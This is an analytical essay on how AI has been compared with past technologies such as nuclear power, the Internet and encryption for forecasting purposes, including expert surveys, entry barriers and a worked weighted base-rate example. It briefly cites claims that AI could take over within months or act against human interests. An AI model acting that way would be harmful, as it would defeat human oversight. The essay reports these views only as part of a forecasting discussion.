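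Early action was the biggest difference. The biologists had already paused risky experiments. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said the biologists spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Most AI safety work in 2015 was about risks at least fifteen years away.

Grace scored people's efforts to prevent a risk, rather than scoring a technology itself. Her AI column also describes more than one date. "Low scientific concern" was true of researchers in 2015, whereas "novelty" referred to events that might follow the arrival of a much more capable AI after 2030. To update the column, a reader would have to check the first against what researchers now think and the second against what people now expect to happen.

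AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* applies Grace's traits to more past cases. One is the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. His case fits most of the traits well, because the threat was new and other scientists took little interest for at least five years. Early action is harder to score. The first atomic bomb came only eleven years after the 1934 patent, but Szilárd may well have expected it to take fifteen or more. The trait depends on the date people predict, so a coder has to look up forecasts from the time, and forecasts for AI vary widely.

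### 2017 to 2020: narrow AI and the military

By 2017 researchers in international security had begun making their own comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of the earlier works, Allen and Chan (2017) evaluated how the United States government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They emphasised goals such as keeping the country's lead, supporting peaceful uses and reducing the risk of catastrophe. An approach like this produces codings of both government policy and technology, which a forecaster would have to separate.

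The political scientist Michael Horowitz scored AI more directly in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He made it unusually clear that he meant narrow AI, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the version of IBM's Watson that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He expected narrow applications to affect armed forces more than any other kind of AI would over the next two decades. He illustrated the uncertainty beyond that with surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049.

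Horowitz's main conclusion was that AI is an "enabler", closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon. Image recognition, for example, can label holiday photographs or search video from military drones, whereas a missile is built to destroy a target. He also scored AI as driven mostly by commercial companies, unlike stealth technology, which has only military uses.

He left open how high the barriers to competing in AI would be, because they depended on two things he thought nobody yet knew. The first was the cost of hardware. Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes much less, and software is easy to copy. If computing kept getting cheaper, AI would spread quickly to any country with advanced technology companies. If it stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, AI would spread mainly through trade, agreements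 between governments or espionage, and the leaders would keep their advantage for longer. The second was whether the most important military uses would come from commercial AI or from secret military research, which is harder to imitate.

So Horowitz gave two possible scores for barriers, much as Vermeer did six years later for a broader set of attributes. He also declined to compare AI with mature military technologies. He thought the use of AI in war had not yet reached a stage comparable even to the first use of the tank in the First World War.

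Horowitz's terms can mislead someone who reads the article now. He placed "transformative AI" between narrow AI and superintelligence, and defined it as AI that can go beyond a narrow task. Any general chatbot of the 2020s would meet that definition, although none is transformative in the sense defined earlier. Two coding sheets from different years could therefore each have a "transformative AI" column that covers entirely different systems.

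Other work from these years reached similar conclusions. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas looked to nuclear weapons for lessons about controlling military AI. According to Hatz, Maas (2019) considered AI as a whole a general-purpose technology, so he thought "arms race" was the wrong name for competition over it, and he stressed how hard it would be to verify limits on military AI. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compared military AI to computers and electricity and found nothing inherently worrying about armed forces using it. It made an exception for some uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear operations.

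Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, focused on nuclear weapons and the Internet. He argued that a technology's effects on world politics depend on its nature and on how much the public sector drives its development. The public sector's role is a useful attribute for comparing analogues. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, so if Horowitz was right that companies were leading AI, AI in 2018 was already very different from nuclear weapons in this respect.

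### 2024 to 2026: AI now and AI to come

Recent codings cover more attributes, but they disagree more. Hatz's review is the best guide to those that compare AI with nuclear technology. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that explicitly used the nuclear domain to draw lessons about AI governance, and she left out those that barely engaged with a nuclear case. The 43 works she included are evidence of how people make the nuclear comparison, but not of how popular it is, because she did not look for works that compare AI only with electricity or the Internet.

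The writers she reviewed usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies could transform society, have civilian and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs and matter strategically. Many also emphasise the scale of the possible harm. They say AI differs because it is software, progresses extremely fast, comes mainly from private companies and is hard to monitor. They add that there is no worldwide agreement about its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

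Hatz mainly concludes that many of these writers' arguments don't depend on AI and nuclear technology being very similar. For example, some use the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason. Other writers borrow the theory of deterrence, or cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to make similar proposals for AI seem less eccentric. These are reasonable uses of history, but a base rate depends on similarity, so a forecaster should not give nuclear technology extra weight just because 43 works found it instructive.

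Hatz also noticed that people chose different parts of nuclear history over time. Earlier studies often looked at the 1940s, when scientists were worried about a bomb that did not exist yet. More recent ones tend to use the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control agreements, which came after governments had the weapons. She suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant analogy changes faster than researchers can study it.

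Hatz calls the shift "apparent", and the dates in her review make it look like a loose tendency. Two of her examples of the earlier approach are from 2021 and 2022, after Maas had written about arms control, and a 2025 study returned to the Baruch Plan.

The sharpest recent disagreement is over physical inputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds parallels between advanced AI chips and nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, are expensive, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain that governments could control. But Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium.

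Both sides know that the chip industry is concentrated. Horowitz and Kahn point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. They still score AI as hard to control, partly because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and partly because they expect the concentration to be temporary. Chinese companies may catch up, and better algorithms may reduce the need for the best chips. The smuggling is evidence about 2025, but any catching up would happen later, so someone who coded only the 2025 supply chain could accept most of their facts and still enter "yes" for controllable physical inputs.

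It also matters whether "control" covers training a model or using one. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024), who favour governing AI through chips, accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that trained models have no nuclear counterpart. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can run it without having trained it. A government might therefore be able to control who trains the next frontier model without being able to control who uses models that have already been published.

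Horowitz and Kahn score AI on two other attributes. They consider it far more widely applicable than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. They also consider its strategic value continuous, meaning that it depends on how well a system performs. With nuclear weapons, having one at all matters most, because even an old, crude one transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn add that a superintelligence might change AI's score on strategic value by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

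*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite view of the nuclear comparison by choosing different attributes. It describes both AI and nuclear energy as having civilian and military uses, global reach and the potential for catastrophe. The two technologies score the same on all three, so the distance between them is 0 and the nuclear case has a weight of 1. If we instead use Horowitz and Kahn's three attributes, code each difference as 1 and treat all three as equally important, the distance is √3, or about 1.73, and the weight falls to about 0.18. Both sets of scores could be correct, because the writers disagree about which attributes matter. They also argue for different policies.

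In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) considers AI similar to nuclear technology in its irreversible risks and its civilian and military uses, but with far lower barriers to entry, because models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights. He compares AI's effects on work to those of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread to that of personal computers, the Internet and mobile phones. He expects familiar institutions to cope with AI's typical effects, but perhaps not with its most extreme ones. His choice of comparison depends partly on which kind of AI he is discussing, since the nuclear comparison covers dangers such as autonomous agents acting against human interests, while the computing comparison is mostly about products people already use.

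### The codings side by side

The table collects these verdicts. A blank means that no work discussed here gives a clear score for that attribute in that period.

| Attribute | 2013–2015: future AGI | 2017–2020: narrow and military AI | 2024–2026: current and expected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | | Horowitz: yes | Horowitz and Kahn: yes |
| Dual use | | Horowitz: yes, but perhaps not for the most important military uses | Makrehchi: yes |
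| High barriers to competing in development | | Horowitz: depends on the cost of computing | Vermeer: depends on the scenario; Makrehchi: no |
| Controllable physical inputs | | | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: yes; Horowitz and Kahn: no |
| Risk of great harm | MIRI: yes | Stanley Center: in some military uses | *The Open-Weight Paradox*: yes |
| Agreement about the risk | Grace: experts are divided | | Hatz: no global consensus |

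This table is reconstructed from sources with different purposes, so it cannot by itself show a trend. Only the harm row has an entry in every period. Its entries go from "yes" to "in some military uses" and back, but that could reflect the sources' different subjects rather than any change over time. MIRI was describing a future AGI, the Stanley Center was describing military applications, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* was comparing AI in general with nuclear energy.

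The row for agreement has a similar problem. Grace asked whether experts were worried, while the writers Hatz reviewed asked whether the world agreed about AI's dangers as it had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Researchers could have become far more worried between 2015 and 2025 without either entry changing.

A blank cell means that the source did not score that attribute, not that the attribute was irrelevant or that its score was "no". For example, MIRI's researchers wanted to know how policy-makers would cope with AGI, and their six features did not include the cost of building it. A forecaster who entered a 0 for cost would be attributing to them a judgment they did not make.

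Sources in the last column also disagree with each other more than some columns differ from one another. Works published less than a year apart give opposite answers on physical inputs. A forecaster who took only one source from each period could find a dramatic change or none, depending on the sources chosen.

### The nearest thing to a repeated scheme

A better test would score AI around 2015, 2020 and 2025 on the same attributes, defined the same way. No published scheme seems to have done this. Economists have come closest with the idea of a general-purpose technology. According to *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the idea in 1995, and economists generally look for three characteristics: the technology spreads throughout the economy, keeps improving quickly, and leads to gains and further innovation in the industries that use it.

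Papers published between 2018 and 2026 disagree about whether AI is a general-purpose technology. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) already calls it one in its subtitle. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) rejects the framework as inadequate for AI because people can build AI into almost any other technology, which makes its spread hard to measure. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) is optimistic but notes that the threshold is high. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI satisfies all three conditions.

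*Position* (2023), a paper about common claims in language model research, applies a related test for general-purpose technologies. Each must be a single recognisable technology, come into wide use across the economy, have many different uses and create many spillovers. Economists have counted 24 technologies that meet these criteria, including the wheel and the printing press. The paper concludes that it is hard to say language models belong with them, partly because they are not one generic technology.

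These verdicts are about different things, so they don't form a sequence. The 2018 paper was about deep learning, the 2023 paper was about language models and the 2026 paper was about AI as a whole. AI as a whole could count as a general-purpose technology even if language models don't, just as electricity could even if light bulbs don't.

The wording of the criteria has varied too. In 2018, the test was whether a technology had the *potential* for use in a wide range of sectors. *AI and the Economy* gives AI a "yes" because it is already used in nearly every sector. A "yes" in 2018 and a "yes" in 2026 would therefore show no change, even though only the second was based on actual use.

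Even a consistent version of this scheme would help only a little in weighting analogues. Steam engines, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the Internet all count as general-purpose technologies, so a "yes" for AI puts it equally close to each of them. A forecaster could use that coding to separate AI from nuclear weapons, but not to decide whether the Internet is a better guide than electricity.

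Horowitz scored AI in 2018 and again, with Kahn, in 2025, and called it a general-purpose technology both times. In 2018 he left open whether expensive hardware would slow AI's spread. In 2025 he and Kahn described the barrier to entry as comparatively low, since anyone can download and modify many advanced models. This is better evidence of a change than codings by two unrelated authors would be. But the 2018 article was about narrow AI that armed forces might adopt, and the 2025 one was about whether an international body could restrict access to AI in general, so part of the difference may come from the different questions they addressed.

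Grace's six traits would be good ones to score again, because she defined each one and explained her scores. The score for early action is the most likely to change. On the AI Futures Project's short timelines, work on the risk that started today would begin less than Grace's fifteen years ahead, so it would no longer count as early.

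## Did AI change, or did the coders' knowledge and definitions?

A later coding of AI can differ from an earlier one because the technology changed, because coders learned more about the same technology, or because they now mean something else by "AI". Around 2016, coders usually had in mind supervised learners, which learn one skill, such as recognising faces, from labelled examples. After 2022 they thought first of language models, and by 2026 they often thought of agents, which can work through long tasks by themselves.

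Suppose a coder scored AI on "can act without a person approving each step" and answered "no" in 2016 and "yes" in 2026. If "AI" meant the most capable systems in use in both years, the technology changed. If it meant face recognition in 2016 and agents in 2026, the two scores describe different technologies, and face recognition may not have changed on this attribute.

How to treat an old score depends on why the new one differs. If the technology changed, the old score is still right for its date. If the coder has since learned that the old score was a mistake, it was never right. If only the definition changed, both scores can be right, but the difference between them is not evidence of a trend.

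### How to tell the causes apart

To test for one cause, a coder varies one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Possible cause | Vary | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The technology changed | Described date | Coder, coding date, meaning of "AI" |
| The coder learned more | Coding date | Coder, described date, meaning of "AI" |
| "AI" came to mean something else | Meaning of "AI" | Coder, coding date, described date |

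Someone who kept a coding sheet from 2016 can split the whole difference into these parts. Write s(c, d, m) for the score a coder gives on coding date c to AI as it is at described date d, where m is the meaning of "AI". The total change is s(2026, 2026, agents) − s(2016, 2016, learners), with "learners" short for supervised learners. It is the sum of these differences:

- Meaning: s(2026, 2026, agents) − s(2026, 2026, learners)
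- Technology: s(2026, 2026, learners) − s(2026, 2016, learners)
- Knowledge: s(2026, 2016, learners) − s(2016, 2016, learners)

The differences add up to the total change because the intermediate scores cancel. The coder needs only two new scores and can produce both in 2026: one for today's supervised learners, and one for those of 2016 as they look in hindsight. The split depends on the order of the steps. Changing the meaning of "AI" first would require scoring the agents of 2016, when hardly any existed.

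Surveys of AI researchers suggest how large these effects can be. In 2016 Katja Grace, who had written the Asilomar study a year earlier, asked 352 researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that she asked about human-level AI in two ways. When the question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061. When the question followed a list of particular jobs and was when machines could do the same for every occupation, the median answer was 2138. Grace considered these the same question, so the wording alone made a difference of 77 years.

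She repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, but the predicted date for the typical milestone was about three years later than before. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a distance that sounds reasonable, such as six years for a fairly hard task, whatever year they are asked. The predicted dates would have moved by six years if everybody did that and not at all if everybody had kept their original dates, so the actual shift was halfway between.

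The 2022 group also expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a poker program had already beaten one of its champions in 2019. So a coding date shows only what a coder could have known, and the coder may not have been up to date.

These surveys are not a clean test of learning. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, so some of the change may come from who answered. Grace's team ran the survey a third time in 2023, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that summarising it requires fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Both steps take judgment, so a different method can also change the result, even if no researcher has changed their mind.

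### Grace's six traits in late 2026

The 2015 column below gives Grace's view of AI safety work at the time. The new scores are for efforts under way in late 2026 to prevent a catastrophe from more capable AI.

| Trait | 2015 | Late 2026 | Main reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes | Yes, but slightly less | People have some experience with agents |
| Low scientific concern | Mostly | No | Scientists' opinions changed |
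| Complex prediction | Yes | Yes | |
| Specific solution | Mixed | Mixed | |
| Low feedback | Yes | Partly | Developers publish new measurements |
| Early action | Yes | Depends on the forecast | Some forecasters expect the event much sooner |

Novelty has changed only slightly. Government by non-humans, one of Grace's examples, still has no precedent. But developers now have some experience with agents, much as the biologists had with dangerous natural organisms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how well the company can oversee agents on its own systems. People may learn something about more capable agents from problems with the current ones.

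Scientific concern has changed most clearly. In the researcher surveys, the share who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022 and was 70 percent in 2023. Of the researchers Grace contacted, 21 percent replied in 2016 and 17 percent in 2022. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but that could be true of both years, so it doesn't easily explain the rise. Wanting more safety research is a weaker attitude than being very concerned.

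Grace also observed that AI researchers rarely led action on the risk, but that is out of date. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor AI's behaviour. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that AI must not be left to improve itself without human oversight. Both men support limits that their own companies would have to obey, much as the biologists of 1974 paused their own experiments.

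Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, goes further. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics. But the biologists disagreed among themselves too, and Grace still counted them as concerned, so by her standard AI now gets a "no" for low concern. This trait describes people, so a change of opinion is a real change in what the coder is scoring, whether or not AI itself has become more dangerous.

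METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That fits 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.

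In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share is below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. If AI's share is half, the same logarithmic calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.4 instead of 1.7.

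Lifland and colleagues had misjudged this themselves. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent. A prediction that depends on such disputes is still much more complicated than the basic physics of climate change, which Grace used as a comparison.

Only some of the proposed solutions would be useful even if AI turned out not to be dangerous. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing and let auditors check how much goes into making models more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent. If the danger wasn't real, this cut would mostly have delayed useful research, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments did. Better supervision of agents is useful to any company that wants them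 to follow instructions, just as better laboratory safety was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

Feedback has improved, though perhaps not in the way that matters most. Grace pointed out that people can learn about a disaster without living through it by measuring something closely tied to it. For example, if carbon dioxide affects the risk of losing the ocean current that warms Europe, carbon dioxide readings are useful feedback even while the current keeps flowing. She found no strong equivalent for AI in 2015.

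Anthropic now publishes how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it divides its computing, and it plans to bring in outside evaluators. Pachocki's limits would rely partly on a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. But nobody knows how closely these numbers track the risk of a catastrophe. Kaplan explains that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it seems fair to rely on it only partly.

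### Whose forecast decides whether action is early?

By Grace's fifteen-year threshold, work that starts in December 2026 is early only if the predicted event comes no sooner than December 2041.

Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On this forecast, work that starts now begins about a year before the event, so the score is "no".

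The median date for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2050, is 24 years away, so on their forecast the score is "yes".

Different definitions don't explain much of this gap. The Institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass top experts at virtually everything far sooner, even though that is harder in most respects. The Institute's question might add some delay, because most of the panel would have to agree that AGI exists.

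New evidence doesn't explain much of the gap between the two groups either. The experts answered in April and May, before METR's report, but in August the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project already gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The groups mostly disagree about how fast AI will progress.

The experts were also very uncertain about the date. They gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, and the chance by the end of 2041 must be a little higher. So even a coder who trusts these experts should put at least 20 percent on "no". Of the 421 forecasters whose answers Epoch AI analysed, 90 percent expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2040, and almost all of them would have to enter "no".

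The AI Futures Project's own forecasts moved a good deal during 2026, but all the dates stayed far inside the fifteen-year limit, so this score remained "no". In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This less demanding milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) improved the forecasting methods but barely changed the dates, and the large revision came in November.

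By contrast, a forecaster who always puts AGI thirty years away would enter "yes" every year. The coding sheet should name the forecast behind each score, since a change in the score could reflect a change of forecaster.

### Barriers to competing at the frontier

Vermeer's list includes high barriers to competing in development, and these have both risen and fallen. Building the best models has become much more expensive. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, costs would rise about eightyfold in five years, and the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

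Spending by whole companies has risen even faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This is the company's total, so a competitor wouldn't need to spend as much to train one model.

A single model may need less computing than the totals suggest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year. But in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, backslashN cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN worries that developers may soon be able to build dangerous models on computers too small for governments to monitor. Another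 user replies that the statement covers only *most* of these models, so the most capable ones may have needed more.

Meanwhile, developers who publish their models' weights have stayed close behind those who don't. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

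Raschka calculated all of these lags in December 2026 with the same index, so neither new knowledge nor a new definition can explain the differences between them. The lags show no clear trend from 2024 to 2026. They exclude closed models that developers had built but not released, so the true lag may be longer.

Even with a fixed method, the coding date matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. A coder who entered "low barriers" for any lag under 90 days would have changed the score within a month, even though the model hadn't become any worse. Averaging the lag over several months is safer.

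Epoch AI calculates such an average with its capabilities index and finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October 2025 as a slight widening. The lag also depends on the skill, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer one for cybersecurity.

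A constant lag can hide a change in the level of competition. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. They say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas the recent open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Being three months behind may therefore be much better commercially in 2026 than it was in 2024.

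Using AI has also become much cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. This helps customers and businesses that build on existing models, but it doesn't make training a new model thirteen times easier.

So the barriers to leading the field have risen, the delay before others catch up has stayed at a few months, and the cost of using a given level of AI has fallen sharply. A short delay doesn't mean that newcomers can enter cheaply, since one of the companies catching up is Amazon. If a sheet has only one row for "barriers", a new coder could change its score from "high" to "low" just by thinking about catching up rather than leading. Separate rows for leading and catching up would prevent this.

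### The same people, asked twice about 2040

The best evidence on learning comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

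In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Institute asked them how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Respondents assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, a technology of the epoch, is comparable to the rise of humans. Transformative AI, as defined earlier, would be level 9 or above.

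The Institute compared the average level that people expected in the two surveys, using only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The experts' average was already close to electricity's level, and it is now slightly above it. Superforecasters moved almost twice as far, which halved the gap between the two groups. In 2025 the largest group of superforecasters, 38 percent, thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade. By 2026 the largest group, 43 percent, thought it would most likely be a technology of the century. The share of experts who thought so rose from 38 to 53 percent.

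Both surveys asked about 2040, so the change can't come from respondents describing a later AI, as it could if the Institute had asked about "AI in fifteen years" each time. It also can't come from new people joining, as they did in Grace's surveys. AI improved between the two surveys, but for a question about 2040 that is only evidence about what is coming. These people changed their expectations. Some of them may still have taken "AI" to mean chatbots in 2025 and agents in 2026, though this is less likely with a question about AI's total impact than with one about what AI is like.

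Some individual forecasts moved more than the averages, in both directions. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one. The probability experts gave to the most extreme outcomes seems to have changed little. They put the chance of level 9 or above at 32 percent in the first survey and 35 percent in the second, although these numbers include people who answered only one of the surveys.

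Nine months is too short to show whether expectations will keep rising. People who keep answering a long series of surveys may also differ from those who drop out, for example by being more interested in AI, and their views may change differently. The scale measures only overall impact, so a forecaster can't use the shift to update a score for barriers or physical assets, since an AI as important as electricity could be easy or hard to control.

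The panel has since answered questions closer to those that forecasters use analogues to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. If the Institute repeats these questions with fixed dates, readers will be able to see whether expectations about danger and regulation change along with expectations about impact.

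## How far does a forecast move when AI is coded differently?

A new coding of AI changes a forecast only if it shifts weight between analogues that had different outcomes. A small example shows how large that shift can be. The past technologies' scores come from Vermeer's table, but the scores for AI are rough guesses, so the resulting percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Three codings and one treaty

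Suppose the question is whether a treaty will limit which states may hold advanced AI. Of Vermeer's four technologies, only nuclear technology has such a treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so it gets a 1 for the outcome and the others get 0. This coding already simplifies, because the treaty limits who may have nuclear weapons but not who may have nuclear power.

In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The Internet gets 0.5 for barriers that were "decreasing over time".

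| | Risk | Dual use | High barriers | Controllable physical assets | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Internet | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Encryption products | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genetic engineering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI as deployed in 2015 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| AI at the frontier in 2025 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| Transformative AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |

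The 2015 row covers products such as photo taggers, which posed little danger and could be built by a small team on ordinary computers. The 2025 row covers models that are expensive to train, on chips that governments can count, and whose dangers people dispute. The last row is based on the assumptions that the dangers are real and that building transformative AI takes huge data centres.

To keep the arithmetic easy, let the distance d between AI and an analogue be the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. Let the analogue's weight be w = 2^(−d), so that each extra point of distance halves the weight.

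The 2025 frontier differs from nuclear technology only on risk, by 0.5, so the distance d is 0.5 and the weight is 0.707. It differs from the Internet by 0.5 on risk and 0.5 on barriers, so d is 1 and the weight is 0.5. It differs from encryption products by 0.5 on risk, 1 on barriers and 1 on physical assets, so d is 2.5 and the weight is 0.177. Genetic engineering has the same distance and weight, but the third difference is on dual use instead of physical assets. The four weights add up to 1.561. Only nuclear technology had the outcome, so the weighted base rate is 0.707/1.561, or 45 percent.

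The other two codings work the same way. Each cell gives the distance and then the weight.

| | Deployed 2015 | Frontier 2025 | Transformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 3 → 0.125 | 0.5 → 0.707 | 0 → 1 |
| Internet | 1.5 → 0.354 | 1 → 0.500 | 1.5 → 0.354 |
| Encryption products | 1 → 0.500 | 2.5 → 0.177 | 2 → 0.250 |
| Genetic engineering | 3 → 0.125 | 2.5 → 0.177 | 2 → 0.250 |
| Total weight | 1.104 | 1.561 | 1.854 |
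| Weighted base rate | 11% | 45% | 54% |

Without weighting, the base rate would be one in four. The 2015 coding gives less than half that rate because it makes AI look most like encryption products. The transformative coding gives more than twice the unweighted rate.

The first two codings differ by 34 points, and they differ in both year and type of system: one describes deployed systems in 2015 and the other describes frontier systems in 2025. Coding the systems deployed in 2025 separates the two effects. If their barriers are moderate (0.5) and their other scores match the frontier's, the result is 29 percent. Ten years of change in deployed systems then accounts for 18 points of the gap, and switching from deployed systems to the frontier accounts for the other 16.

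The halving rule also affects the results. Transformative AI has the same scores as nuclear technology, which got a treaty, yet the result is only 54 percent because the other three analogues keep some weight. No coding of AI can give a higher figure under this rule. The choice of coding matters more when a forecaster discounts dissimilar cases more sharply. If each point of distance divided the weight by four instead of two, the three results would be 4, 62 and 80 percent.

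### Changing one score at a time

Starting from the 2025 frontier coding, we can change one score and leave the rest alone.

| Change to the 2025 frontier coding | Weighted base rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Risk from 0.5 to 0 | 34% |
| Risk from 0.5 to 1 | 54% |
| Dual use from 1 to 0 | 34% |
| High barriers from 1 to 0 | 23% |
| Controllable physical assets from 1 to 0 | 34% |

Barriers have the largest effect because nuclear technology is the only analogue that scores 1 on them. Lowering AI's barriers score from 1 to 0 halves the weight of nuclear technology and doubles the weights of encryption products and genetic engineering. The Internet's weight stays the same because its score of 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. Physical assets matter less because the Internet and genetic engineering also score 1 on them. When AI's physical assets score falls to 0, all three technologies lose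 weight and only encryption products gain.

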